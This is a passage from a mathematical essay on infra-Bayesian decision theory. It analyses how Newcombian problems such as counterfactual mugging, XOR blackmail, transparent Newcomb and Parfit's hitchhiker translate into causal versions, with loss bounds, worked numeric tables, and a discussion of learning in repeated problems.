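The first two terms on the right are the value of the misprediction, and the left side is at least Θ(π′)(U_γ), the lowest expected utility in the set that contains ν. So no misprediction is worth less than the original value minus δ(γ), which proves the bound. The theorem follows when δ(γ) tends to 0. The argument uses only the policies under comparison, so it also covers problems where the agent has only a few policies.

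The bound also limits how badly the causal version can mislead an agent. Let ρ be the best policy in the causal version and σ the best in the original. Leaving out the utility functions, we have

Θ(ρ) ≥ Θ_c(ρ) ≥ Θ_c(σ) ≥ Θ(σ) − δ(γ).

An agent that plans with the causal version therefore loses at most δ(γ) in the original problem. The bound is this tight because the translation never overvalues a policy. With an approximation that could be wrong by δ in either direction, the loss could reach 2δ, because the agent might choose an overvalued policy over an undervalued one.

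For crisp belief functions with closed, convex sets, no smaller quantity can replace δ(γ). When a correct prediction allows only one distribution, ν, we can set the reward at each step to *x* if the history so far is more likely under ν than under μ, and to 0 otherwise. By the formula for the discounted distance, E_ν[U_γ] then exceeds E_μ[W] by exactly *x* · d_γ(μ, ν), so the misprediction is worse than the correct prediction by *x* · d_γ(μ, ν) − E_μ[γ^τ]. The minimax theorem extends this to sets, as it did without discounting. So δ(γ) is the largest fall in value that the translation can cause for any policy and any rewards up to *x*. If δ(γ) does not tend to 0, some rewards make some policy's value substantially wrong for discount factors arbitrarily close to 1, although the rewards we care about may be unaffected.

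### A prediction about a late act

A landlord has a good room and a bare one. At step 0 she gives a tenant the good room, for as long as he stays, if and only if she predicts that he would return a lost purse at step *T*. The purse turns up with probability *q* whichever room he has. The good room gives a reward of *v* at every step, the bare room gives nothing, and returning the purse reduces his reward by a negligible amount. The tenant can either return the purse or keep it, and neither policy depends on which room he was given.

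An honest tenant whom the landlord predicts correctly gets *v*. If she wrongly expects him to keep the purse, he sits in the bare room until step *T*. With probability *q* the purse then turns up, he returns it and enters Nirvana, so the misprediction is worth *q* · γ^T. The two predictions lead to different rooms at step 0, so the distance between the resulting distributions is 1. The condition at a given γ is therefore

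*x* ≤ *q* · γ^T.

The table gives the largest *x* when the purse is certain to turn up. For any other *q*, multiply by *q*.

| Step of the predicted act | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.606 | 0.951 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.368 | 0.905 |

Suppose the good room is worth 0.5 and the purse is certain to turn up. With γ = 0.99, the translation lowers the value of honesty from 0.5 to 0.366 when *T* = 100 and to 0.0066 when *T* = 500. A tenant with γ = 0.999 who has to wait 500 steps would get 0.606 from a wrong prediction, more than the 0.5 he gets from a correct one, so honesty keeps its full value. The longest delay at which honesty keeps its full value is 68 steps for γ = 0.99 and 692 steps for γ = 0.999.

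Honesty is still better than theft in all these cases, since a correctly predicted thief gets nothing. But the tenant can choose wrongly if he also has the option of living elsewhere, in a room that gives 0.45 at every step and has no predictor. At γ = 0.99 and *T* = 100, he compares 0.45 for moving with 0.366 for staying, and moves out. Staying and being honest would have given him 0.5 in the original problem, so he loses 0.05. The bound allows a loss of up to 0.5 − 0.366 = 0.134.

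It matters that each of the tenant's two policies has him act the same way in both rooms. If his actions could depend on the room, the landlord might choose his room by predicting only what he would do in the good one. A wrong prediction would then put him in the bare room, where he could not show her that she was wrong, however patient he was. The same problem arises in transparent Newcomb.

With *T* fixed, γ^T tends to 1 as the agent becomes more patient. Suppose the good room is worth 1, as much as Nirvana, and the purse is certain to turn up. The inequality then fails at every γ below 1, by a margin of 1 − γ^T. For *T* = 100, this margin is 0.634 at γ = 0.99, 0.095 at γ = 0.999 and 0.010 at γ = 0.9999. The theorem still applies because the margin vanishes in the limit. If *q* is smaller than *x*, no amount of patience helps, because *q* · γ^T cannot exceed *q*.

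### What discounting adds to the condition

For any one misprediction, as γ approaches 1, the discounted distance rises to the total variation distance and the discounted chance of exposure rises to the undiscounted chance. A problem that meets the discounted condition therefore also meets the undiscounted condition with the same *x*.

The converse holds when the agent can contradict predictions only during the first *H* steps. If the undiscounted condition is satisfied, *x* times the effect is at most the chance of exposure. Discounting multiplies that chance by at least γ^H and cannot increase the distance, so δ(γ) is at most 1 − γ^H, which tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. The two conditions are therefore the same in the limit for a problem that ends after a fixed number of steps.

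At a fixed γ, though, discounting can also make a problem easier to translate, since the effect may come later than the exposure. In the story of Anubis, suppose everyone enters the afterlife at step 0 and enjoys a reward of 0.9 at each step. One in a hundred finds the treasure immediately. The other ninety-nine are safe until step *S*, when Ammit devours those whom Anubis has predicted to be thieves. An honest agent predicted to be a thief gets

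0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 × (1 − γ^S),

and this is at least 0.9 if γ^S is no more than about 0.0011. At γ = 0.99, a postponement of 676 steps is enough, because by then the agent has already received almost all the utility it is going to get. At γ = 0.999 Anubis would have to wait about 6,800 steps. No fixed postponement is enough for every γ, so in the limit the problem still fails, as it must if the undiscounted condition fails.

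### Delays that outrun patience

Delays can still cause trouble if they grow fast enough as the agent becomes more patient. Suppose the delay *T* in the landlord's problem depends on γ. If *T* = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999, then γ^T tends to 1/*e*, about 0.368, as γ approaches 1, and *x* can never be much higher than that. If *T* = 5/(1 − γ), the limit is about 0.0067. If *T* grows faster, say as 1/(1 − γ)², then γ^T tends to 0 and no positive *x* satisfies the condition in the limit. The delay stops mattering in the limit only if *T* grows more slowly than 1/(1 − γ).

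The same thing can happen in a single problem that never changes, if it contains infinitely many predictions with longer and longer delays. Suppose a purse turns up at every even step from step 2 on, and at each step *n* from step 1 on, the landlord predicts what the tenant will do with the purse at step 2*n*. The tenant starts in the good room, again worth 0.5, and the landlord moves him to the bare room for good the first time she foresees a theft. The tenant's policy is a fixed list of which purses to return. This problem satisfies Appel's requirement that remote parts of a policy make little difference now, because the purse at step 2*n* affects nothing before step *n*. It also meets the undiscounted condition with *x* = 1, because any two different lists lead to different acts at some even step, where the tenant is certain to expose the error.

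A tenant who returns every purse gets 0.5 if the landlord always predicts correctly. If she makes one mistake, about the purse at step 2*n*, he has the good room until step *n*, the bare room until step 2*n*, and Nirvana afterwards. This is worth

0.5 × (1 − γ^n) + γ^(2n),

so the mistake costs him 0.5γ^n − γ^(2n). The cost is greatest when γ^n = 0.25, where it equals 0.0625. At γ = 0.99 the worst mistake is the one the landlord makes at step 138 and the tenant exposes at step 276. At γ = 0.999 these steps are about 1,386 and 2,772, but the loss is the same. A more patient tenant worries about later mistakes, and honesty is worth about 0.4375 to him in the causal version however patient he becomes. Offered a room elsewhere at 0.45, he always moves out.

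With rewards up to *x*, the corresponding loss tends to *x*²/4, so lowering the ordinary rewards relative to Nirvana reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. Shorter foresight can eliminate it. If the landlord looked just ten steps ahead each time, the tenant would lose nothing from a mistake at γ = 0.99, because Nirvana ten steps later is worth 0.904 of what it would be worth at once, well above the 0.5 he is missing. Even foresight that grows with time is harmless if it grows slowly enough. For example, if she looks about √*n* steps ahead at step *n*, the delay at γ = 0.99 is too short to harm the tenant until about step 4,800, when all the remaining rewards are together worth less than 10⁻²⁰.

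Whether a delay matters depends on how often the agent discounts. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* discounts once per episode (a complete run through the problem), so an act late in an episode is worth no less than an early one. Appel's version discounts at every step, so predictions about the distant future can make the translation fail. Appel finds this failure fairly sensible, since good behaviour is hard to learn anyway when an act and its results are far apart in time.

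## The condition applied to the standard problems

Appel, commenting as Diffractor, judged Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail to be fair, and transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker to be unfair. Appel's informal criterion was whether an agent would have a good chance of proving a wrong prediction wrong. We can quantify these judgements by calculating the largest *x* that each problem allows from the ratio of the chance of exposure to the total variation distance. The problems all end within a few steps, so we can ignore delay. Appel calculated figures only for the hitchhiker, and we calculated the others here from Appel's definitions.

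Newcomb's problem allows *x* = 1, because a mispredicted agent always reaches the boxes and exposes the error. The same is true of Death in Damascus, another problem that Appel lists. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death predicts where he will be and waits there. For a fee, the traveller can let a coin decide, and Death cannot predict the coin. If survival is worth 1, or 0.9 after the fee, staying and fleeing are each worth 0 and tossing the coin is worth 0.45. A traveller who does anything other than what Death expects contradicts the prediction at once, so the translation preserves all three values.

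### Counterfactual mugging

Let losing $100 have a utility of 0 and gaining $10,000 a utility of 1. Getting nothing is then worth 100/10,100, or about 0.0099. A policy of paying is worth 0.5, and a policy of refusing is worth about 0.0099.

Suppose Omega mistakes a payer for a refuser. On heads, the agent gets nothing. On tails, Omega asks for the money, as it would ask anyone, and the agent exposes the error by paying, so the chance of exposure is ½. Payers and refusers have different histories whichever way the coin lands, so the distance is 1. Both values are the same if Omega mistakes a refuser for a payer, so the largest *x* is ½.

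Appel's theorem therefore covers only agents for whom the best ordinary outcome is worth at most half as much as Nirvana. Here the $10,000 is worth just as much as Nirvana, and yet the translation does no damage. A payer whom Omega takes for a refuser gets

½ × 0.0099 + ½ × 1 ≈ 0.505,

slightly more than the 0.5 she gets from a correct prediction. A refuser whom Omega takes for a payer gets 1, from the prize on heads and Nirvana on tails. Both policies keep their values.

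Let *a* be the utility of paying on tails, *n* that of getting nothing on heads, and *w* that of winning the prize. A payer gets (*a* + *w*)/2 from a correct prediction and (1 + *n*)/2 from a wrong one, so a wrong prediction harms her only if *a* + *w* > 1 + *n*. Since *w* is at most 1, this requires *a* > *n*, which means she would have to prefer losing $100 to getting nothing.

An admirer of Omega might feel that way. If he values both giving Omega money and receiving money from it at 0.9, and getting nothing at 0, the translation lowers his value for paying from 0.9 to 0.5. The limit of ½ on *x* protects agents like him, though agents who simply want more money don't need it.

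In causal form, the agent faces two possible environments. In the first, heads brings $10,000, and refusing on tails leads to Nirvana. In the second, heads brings nothing, and paying on tails leads to Nirvana. After the coin lands tails and Omega asks for the money, the agent still counts the utility of the heads branch, which contributes 0.5 in the first environment and about 0.005 in the second, whatever the agent now does. Paying therefore gives 0.5 in the first environment and 0.505 in the second, while refusing gives 1 and 0.0099. The worst cases, 0.5 for paying and 0.0099 for refusing, are the same as before the toss, so the agent pays the $100, even though neither environment depends on its policy.

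A fair coin is only just good enough. With the same utilities, paying keeps its full value as long as the chance of tails is at least 0.4975. Suppose Omega uses a biased coin that lands tails with probability 0.1. Paying is then worth 0.9 in the original problem. If Omega takes the payer for a refuser, she has a 0.1 chance of Nirvana and otherwise gets nothing, so the misprediction is worth

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.109.

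The value of paying falls to 0.109. Refusing is still worth only 0.0099, so the agent makes the right choice between the two.

Suppose the agent can decline the game before the toss and take a guaranteed $4,950, which is worth 0.5. It should play and be willing to pay, since that earns $8,990 on average. In the causal version, it values playing at 0.109, so it takes the guaranteed money and gives up $4,040 on average. Nirvana would have to be worth at least 8.9 times the prize to restore the original value of paying. The general condition, which must also protect the admirer, requires a factor of 10.

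### XOR blackmail

Let the chance of termites be 0.1. A sound house is worth 1 to the owner if she keeps her $1,000 and 0.999 if she pays it, and an infested house is worth 0.

If the predictor mistakes a refuser for a payer, he sends the letter when the house is sound, which it is with probability 0.9. She refuses and exposes the error. If he mistakes a payer for a refuser, he sends the letter only when there are termites, so she has a 0.1 chance of exposing the error by paying. Either way, the state of the house when the letter comes is the opposite of what it would be under a correct prediction. The distance is 1 for both errors, and the largest *x* is 0.1.

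This is as low as for counterfactual mugging with the biased coin, where the translation destroyed most of the value of paying. Here it changes nothing:

| Owner's policy | Predictor expects refusal | Predictor expects payment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Pay | 1 | 0.8991 | 0.8991 |

A refuser whom the predictor mistakes for a payer gets nothing in the 10% of cases with termites and enters Nirvana in the other 90%. This equals the 0.9 she gets from a correct prediction, because a sound house with no payment is worth as much as Nirvana. If it were worth less, she would gain from the error. A payer whom the predictor mistakes for a refuser does better still. She gets no letter and keeps her $1,000 when her house is sound, and she gets the letter, pays and enters Nirvana when it has termites.

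The error with the low chance of exposure therefore benefits the owner. Neither error can hurt an owner who cares only about her house and her money, however rare termites are. The largest *x* still falls as termites become rarer, and it is one in a million when the chance of termites is one in a million.

The misprediction can harm the owner only if she cares about the letter itself. Suppose she collects such letters, and values getting one at 0.9 and everything else at 0. A policy of paying brings her a letter with probability 0.9, so it is worth 0.81. If the predictor takes her for a refuser, she gets a letter with probability only 0.1, so the misprediction is worth only 0.1 even though the letter then leads to Nirvana.

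Appel informally judged XOR blackmail fair, relying on a chance of about 90% that the owner can prove the blackmailer wrong when he expects payment. A sensible owner refuses to pay, so this is the error she has to worry about. The general condition also includes the blackmailer's error about owners who pay, on behalf of the collector.

Appel also calls counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail pseudocausal. This is correct if Nirvana is infinitely good, because a mispredicted agent in either problem has some chance of exposing the error. If Nirvana is worth 1, a pseudocausal problem has to allow *x* = 1, but counterfactual mugging allows only ½ and XOR blackmail only 0.1. The two then behave like pseudocausal problems only for agents with ordinary preferences about money.

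### Transparent Newcomb

If a perfect predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both full boxes, the agent never sees them full. The chance of exposure is 0 and the distance is 1, so no positive *x* satisfies the condition.

There are four policies, because the agent may act differently when B is full and when it is empty. The utilities are the amounts of money divided by $1,001,000.

| If B is full | If B is empty | Original value | Value in causal form |
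|---|---|---|---|
| Take B | Take both | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Take B | Take B | 0.999 | 0 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Take both | Take B | 0 | 0 |

The policies in the first and third rows tie, because a predictor that mistakes the first for the third leaves the agent with $1,000. Appel noted this tie in 2020, when Nirvana still had infinite reward, so increasing that reward cannot break it.

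A small error rate does not help. At an accuracy of 99%, an agent whom the predictor expects to take both boxes still finds B full with probability 0.01, and can then expose the error by leaving A behind. The distance is 0.99, since a correct and a wrong prediction share a 0.01 chance of an empty box, and the largest *x* is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. The value of the best policy still falls from 0.989 to 0.011, exactly the value of always taking both boxes.

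The tie persists because taking both full boxes earns $1,001,000, which is worth as much as Nirvana on this scale. An agent that always takes both gets this outcome with probability 0.01 from a correct prediction, and an agent that would leave A behind gets Nirvana with the same probability from a wrong one. If we halve all the ordinary utilities, Nirvana is worth more than both full boxes. Leaving A behind is then worth about 0.0105 and taking both about 0.0055, so the agent chooses correctly by a small margin.

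Appel also suggested a way to give the agent a chance of exposure when the predictor is perfect. The agent forms an intention, and a coin makes it do the opposite with some small probability, say 0.01. The predictor knows how the coin will land and bases her decision on the act that would result. Suppose she wrongly believes that the agent intends to take both boxes on seeing them full. If the coin will reverse the intention, she expects the agent to take only B, so she fills it. The agent sees the full box and intends to leave A behind, which contradicts her prediction of its intention.

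The coin raises the chance of exposure from 0 to 0.01. That is enough if Nirvana is infinitely good, as it was when Appel proposed this device. If Nirvana is worth only 1, the largest *x* is 0.01, and the best policy is worth 0.011 in causal form, compared with 0.989 in the original.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Appel's figures, as before, are 99% accuracy and utilities of 0 for dying, 0.4 for paying and 0.5 for cheating. If the driver mistakes a payer for a cheat, the agent reaches the city with probability 0.01 and exposes the error there. The outcomes of a correct prediction and this wrong one overlap only in a 0.01 chance of death, so the distance is 0.99 and the largest *x* is again about 0.0101. If the driver mistakes a cheat for a payer, the chance of exposure and the distance are both 0.99, so this error is harmless.

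When Nirvana is worth 1, the value of paying falls from 0.396 to 0.01, and Nirvana would have to be worth 39.6 to restore it. The general condition requires 49.5 because it allows for an agent that values surviving and paying at 0.5, the highest utility in the problem.

The problem is easier to translate into a causal one when the driver is less perceptive. With an accuracy of *r*, a correctly predicted payer gets 0.4*r* and a mispredicted one gets 1 − *r*, so paying keeps its full value if *r* is no more than about 0.714. Paying is already the better policy in the original problem when *r* is above about 0.556. Between these two limits, the causal version reproduces the problem exactly. As *r* rises above 0.714, paying becomes more valuable in the original problem but less valuable in the causal version.

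The low value of 0.01 causes no mistake when the only alternative is cheating, which is worth 0.005. But any certain alternative worth between 0.01 and 0.396 leads the agent to turn down the lift, as the option of walking did. If the alternative is worth 0.2, the agent loses 0.196 by this mistake.

### When a lower value leads to a wrong choice

Each of these mistakes needed a third option, because the translation never lowers a policy's value below that of the worst policy in the problem. With only two policies, the agent may be indifferent, but it never prefers the worse one.

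This protection disappears when an agent is unsure which problem it faces and translates each hypothesis separately. Suppose the hitchhiker gives equal weight to Appel's driver and to a generous driver who rescues everyone. With the generous driver, paying is worth 0.4 and cheating is worth 0.5. The translation preserves both values because everyone reaches the city.

| | Paying | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
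| Original problems | ½ × 0.396 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.398 | ½ × 0.005 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.2525 |
| Causal versions | ½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.205 | ½ × 0.005 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.2525 |

The agent should pay, but in the causal versions it cheats. Paying is better in the original problems if Appel's driver has a weight above about 0.20, whereas in the causal versions her weight must exceed 0.95. The difference between 0.01 and 0.005 is too small to outweigh even a modest gain from cheating under another hypothesis.

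For an agent with known utilities, we can check whether a translation is safe without calculating *x*. The translation is safe if the best policy keeps its value, because no other policy can gain from the translation and overtake it. In XOR blackmail, we only need to consider a refuser whom the predictor mistakes for a payer, and in counterfactual mugging, a payer whom Omega mistakes for a refuser. The translation is also safe if the best policy loses value but stays above the original values of all the others.

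Appel's condition covers every utility function between 0 and *x*, so a problem can fail it completely and still cause no trouble for the agent we care about.

If the hitchhiker's driver and an ordinary blackmailer both predict perfectly, the driver rescues exactly those people who would pay her, and the blackmailer threatens exactly those who would pay him. In both problems, someone who would pay but is predicted to refuse has no chance of exposing the error. The distance is therefore 1, and no positive *x* satisfies the condition.

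For the hitchhiker, the value of paying falls from 0.4 to 0, because a driver who expects a refusal leaves the agent to die. For the blackmailer's victim, suppose being left alone is worth 0.9, paying 0.5, and defying the threat 0. The best policy is to refuse, which is worth 0.9 because the blackmailer leaves refusers alone. If he wrongly expects payment, he makes the threat, the victim refuses, and the contradiction is worth 1. Refusing is still worth 0.9 and paying 0.5.

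The two problems have the same structure and differ only in the agent's preferences. As with the lamp, the translation is harmless when the policy is meant to prevent a bad situation, but harmful when the policy is meant to bring about a good one. Appel drew this distinction in 2020 to explain which problems with perfect predictors cause difficulty.

The table gives the chance of exposure and the distance for the misprediction that limits *x*, with Nirvana worth 1. The last column gives the value of the next-best policy that acts differently when it matters. This value is the same before and after the translation.

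| Problem | Chance of exposure | Distance | Largest *x* | Best policy | Value before | Value after | Rival policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, perfect predictor | 1 | 1 | 1 | take B | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Counterfactual mugging, fair coin | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | pay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |
| Counterfactual mugging, 10% chance of tails | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | pay | 0.9 | 0.109 | 0.0099 |
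| XOR blackmail, 10% chance of termites | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | refuse | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8991 |
| Transparent Newcomb, 99% accuracy | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0101 | take B if full | 0.989 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Transparent Newcomb, perfect predictor | 0 | 1 | none | take B if full | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, 99% accuracy | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0101 | pay | 0.396 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, perfect driver | 0 | 1 | none | pay | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
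| Ordinary blackmail, perfect predictor | 0 | 1 | none | refuse | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

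## Learning in repeated problems with predictors

So far the agent has known its belief function from the start. A learning agent has to find out from experience how the world responds, and it can test a claim about what would have happened in some situation only by reaching that situation. Suppose an agent plays transparent Newcomb every day against a perfect predictor and always takes both boxes, so B is empty every day. This record fits equally well with a predictor who fills B for agents who would leave A behind and with one who never fills B. If the agent then resolves to leave A behind whenever it finds B full, and B stays empty, it can't tell whether the predictor has misjudged it or never fills B.

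Kosoy studies repeated problems because repetition gives the agent evidence to learn from. She objects that people debating decision theories usually give the agent a finished model of the world, in whatever form each theory needs, without asking whether an agent could learn such a model.

### What ordinary reinforcement learning picks up

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned the most. A simple version keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action in each situation. Kosoy argues that almost any reasonable program of this kind learns to take only B in repeated Newcomb's problem. If the predictor foresees each day's choice, $1,000,000 follows every choice of B alone and $1,000 follows every choice of both boxes, so the average for B alone is higher, and the program can learn to choose it without a model of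 why. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an early experiment in which unmodified learning programs learned to choose the action with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem.

The result depends on what the predictor predicts. Suppose she foresees only the program's habits, and fills B as long as the program usually takes B alone. A program that experiments by taking both boxes one day in twenty gets $1,001,000 on those days and $1,000,000 on the others. It shifts towards taking both, and she stops filling B. Taking both boxes then yields $1,000 and taking B alone yields nothing, so the program never shifts back. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a general result of this kind by Bell and colleagues (2021).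 Programs that learn the values of actions can settle only on *ratifiable* policies, those whose actions still look best once the world has adjusted to the policy, and the best policy may not be ratifiable.

Kosoy says that ordinary reinforcement learning fails in repeated counterfactual mugging. Suppose the coin lands tails, heads, tails, heads, and the program is disposed to pay in the first two rounds and refuse in the last two. Its rewards are −$100, $10,000, $0 and $0. It made a choice only in the first and third rounds, so its average reward is −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, and the $10,000 counts towards neither. The program therefore learns to refuse and earns nothing from then on, while a policy of paying would earn $4,950 a round on average.

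Kosoy reports the same failure in repeated XOR blackmail. After a letter, paying loses $1,000 on average and refusing loses $1,000,000, so the program learns to pay. If the chance of termites is 1%, the program loses an average of $10,990 a round, while an owner who refuses loses $10,000. This is the evidential reasoner's mistake, and Kosoy suggests that one might simply classify reinforcement learning as evidential decision theory.

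A program could avoid both failures by choosing a whole policy at the start of each round and keeping an average payoff for each policy. In counterfactual mugging, the averages would be $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing. Kosoy grants that such a learner is easy to build from Exp3, a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs an opponent may control. She dismisses it as blind trial and error because it can't use what it learns about one policy to judge another, and the number of policies soon becomes enormous. But the learner would work even in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, as long as the predictor responds to the policy chosen for that round. Fairness therefore matters less for a learner that can try whole policies than for one that reasons from the actions and observations in its record.

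### Regret and learnability

A learner's *regret* is the value it gives up by not knowing from the start which problem it faces. For a belief function Θ and discount factor γ, the regret of a policy π is

Reg(π, Θ, γ) = max over σ of Θ(σ)(U_γ) − Θ(π)(U_γ).

Here π is a policy for the whole sequence of rounds and can depend on what the agent has seen, so it can explore first and exploit later. A class of belief functions is *learnable* if a single family of policies, one for each γ, has regret that tends to 0 as γ tends to 1 for every belief function in the class. A sufficiently patient agent can explore for many rounds with little loss.

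Some classes are not learnable, however patient the agent is. Suppose the agent must go through one of two doors and can never return. It gets a reward of 1 at every step behind one door and 0 behind the other, and the class contains both arrangements. Whichever door the agent chooses, its regret is 1 under one of the arrangements.

Brittany Gelb's series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, extends these notions from ordinary learning theory to crisp causal belief functions. Gelb proves that if a countable class of them is learnable, an agent learns it by giving every member some positive weight and following a policy with the best weighted average of worst-case values. Suppose that the agent's regret under one member did not tend to 0. Because that member has positive weight, the agent's weighted average regret would exceed some fixed positive amount for values of γ arbitrarily close to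 1. But the policies that learn the class have a weighted average regret that tends to 0, so they would do better than the agent's policy, which contradicts the choice of that policy as the best.

Appel's condition connects this result to problems with predictors. Since the causal version Θ_c never overvalues a policy and undervalues it by at most δ(γ), every policy π satisfies

Reg(π, Θ, γ) ≤ Reg(π, Θ_c, γ) + δ(γ).

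An agent with low regret in the causal version therefore also has low regret in the original, provided that δ(γ) tends to 0 and the rewards stay within *x*. If these conditions hold for every problem in a class and the causal versions are learnable, the policies that learn them also learn the originals.

Neither result shows that the causal versions are learnable. Kosoy mentions that crisp models with finitely many states are learnable if, for example, the agent can always force a return to the starting state. Appel's translation doesn't produce such models, because its states are entire histories and the agent can't leave Nirvana.

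### Contradictions as missing probability

Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (posted on 3 December 2025, according to LessWrong's index) gives a later formulation that is designed for repeated problems and does not use Nirvana. When the agent contradicts a prediction, Gelb removes the probability of that event from the calculation.

The basic object is a *contribution*, a function θ that gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, with a total of at most 1. It is a probability distribution from which some probability may be missing, and the missing part is the probability of a contradiction. Outcomes carry losses from 0 to 1, and the expected loss is the sum of θ(h)L(h) over all outcomes h. Missing probability adds nothing to this sum, so a contradiction counts as a loss of 0, the best possible result. If we write utility as U = 1 − L, then for a distribution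 μ and an agent with policy π′

E_μ[U(h) · 1(h ∼ π′)] + μ(h ≁ π′) = 1 − E_μ[L(h) · 1(h ∼ π′)].

The left side is the value Appel assigns to a misprediction when Nirvana is worth 1, and the right side is 1 minus the expected loss when the contradictory histories are missing. The two methods therefore give the same answer for a single round.

A *supracontribution* represents uncertainty about the right contribution. It is a closed, convex set of contributions that contains the zero function and, for each contribution in the set, every smaller one. The smaller ones have lower expected losses, so including them never affects the worst case, which is now the highest expected loss in the set. The sets are "fuzzy" because a distribution can belong to one partially. If a set contains 0.7 times a distribution but no larger multiple, the distribution belongs to it to degree 0.7.

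A *semi-environment* is an environment that responds to each action with a contribution over the next observation, so the probabilities at each step may sum to less than 1. A set of semi-environments generates a *law*, the fuzzy counterpart of a causal belief function. The law assigns to each policy the smallest supracontribution that contains the results of running that policy against every semi-environment in the set.

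A *fuzzy supra-POMDP* generates such a law one step at a time. It is the counterpart of an infra-POMDP, with supracontributions for the starting state and for each transition. To build one for a repeated problem with a predictor, Gelb makes each state a pair: the policy that the predictor expects for the current round, and the observations so far in that round. The agent begins completely uncertain about the first part. The transition rule then has three cases:

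- If the agent's action agrees with the expected policy, the original problem determines the probabilities of the next observation.
- If the action disagrees, the rule returns only the zero function, and all the remaining probability vanishes.
- At the end of a round, the agent is again completely uncertain about the policy the predictor expects.

The predictor may therefore make a new error in each round, but she can't change her prediction halfway through one.

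### Transparent Newcomb, round by round

Gelb's examples include a version of transparent Newcomb with a slightly unreliable predictor. The predictor always fills B for an agent who would take only B on seeing it full. For an agent who would take both boxes on seeing B full, the predictor fills B by mistake with probability ε. Let ε be 0.01. The loss is 0 for getting $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1,000,000, about 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing.

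An agent that always takes both boxes has an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.989 in every round if the predictor is right about it, and the predictor's errors never increase this loss. A restrained agent, which leaves A behind when B is full and takes both boxes when B is empty, loses only 0.001 a round if the predictor is right about it.

Suppose in the first round she wrongly expects the restrained agent to take both full boxes. With probability 0.99, B is empty and the agent takes both boxes, for a loss of 0.999. With probability 0.01, B is full and the agent leaves A behind, so this 0.01 of probability vanishes and adds no loss. The expected loss is 0.989, so the two agents tie after one round, as they did with Nirvana worth 1.

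If she makes the same error in the second round, the remaining probability falls by another 1%, to 0.99² = 0.9801, and the average loss per round is 0.9801 × 0.999 ≈ 0.979. The restrained agent is now slightly ahead. After 100 rounds of error the remaining probability is 0.366, and after 1,000 rounds it is 0.00004. Permanent error does the restrained agent almost no harm in a long game, because the agent is almost certain to find B full at some point and expose the error.

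The predictor can do more damage by making a limited number of errors. If she is wrong in *m* rounds out of *n*, the average expected loss is

0.99^m × [0.999*m* + 0.001(*n* − *m*)] / *n*.

In a game of 1,000 rounds, this is highest when she errs about 99 times. The table gives the highest value for games of different lengths.

| Rounds | Restrained agent, worst case | Agent that always takes both |
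|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 0.903 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.989 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.989 |

From about 99,000 rounds on, no pattern of errors is worse for the restrained agent than correct predictions, and its loss is the same as in the original problem.

Each loss belongs to a complete history, so when probability vanishes here, the losses from earlier rounds vanish with it. In Appel's version, Nirvana gives a reward at each step, and an agent that enters it keeps its earlier losses. In that version, a permanently misjudged agent finds an average of 99 empty boxes before a full one, but those losses also become negligible in a long enough game.

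Gelb proves that the same thing happens in any problem that satisfies Gelb's own version of pseudocausality and repeats rounds of a fixed finite length forever, with discounting per round. As γ tends to 1, the lowest expected loss in the fuzzy model tends to the lowest expected loss in the original problem. Any family of policies that comes arbitrarily close to the optimum in the fuzzy model also does so in the original problem.

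The proof takes the optimal policy π* that the condition provides and lets L* be its loss per round. By the condition, any misprediction that raises the loss of π* above L* must also give it some chance of a contradiction. Only finitely many extreme mispredictions matter, so there is a number α below 1 such that at most a fraction α of the probability survives each harmful one. After *m* harmful rounds, the total expected loss is at most α^m. It is also at most

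1 − γ^m + γ^m L*,

which is what the agent would lose if the harmful rounds came first and each had a loss of 1. When *m* is small, this second bound is close to L* for a patient agent. When *m* is large, the first bound is close to 0. An opponent who chooses the worst *m* therefore can't keep the loss above L* in the limit.

Gelb's condition is closest to Appel's 2020 definition of pseudocausality. Appel compared the distributions that the belief function allows for each pair of policies, but Gelb compares only how good the policies are, and only with one optimal policy. The noisy game above satisfies Gelb's condition for any positive ε. The condition fails with a perfect predictor, because the restrained agent could produce the history "B is empty; takes both", which is not optimal.

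A perfect predictor is harmless if she predicts what the agent would do when B is empty, rather than when it is full. In another of Gelb's versions, she leaves B empty if and only if she expects the agent to take both boxes on finding it empty. The best policy is to take only B when B is empty and both boxes when B is full, which earns $1,001,000 every time. If she misjudges such an agent and leaves B empty, the agent takes only B, which immediately shows that her prediction was wrong.

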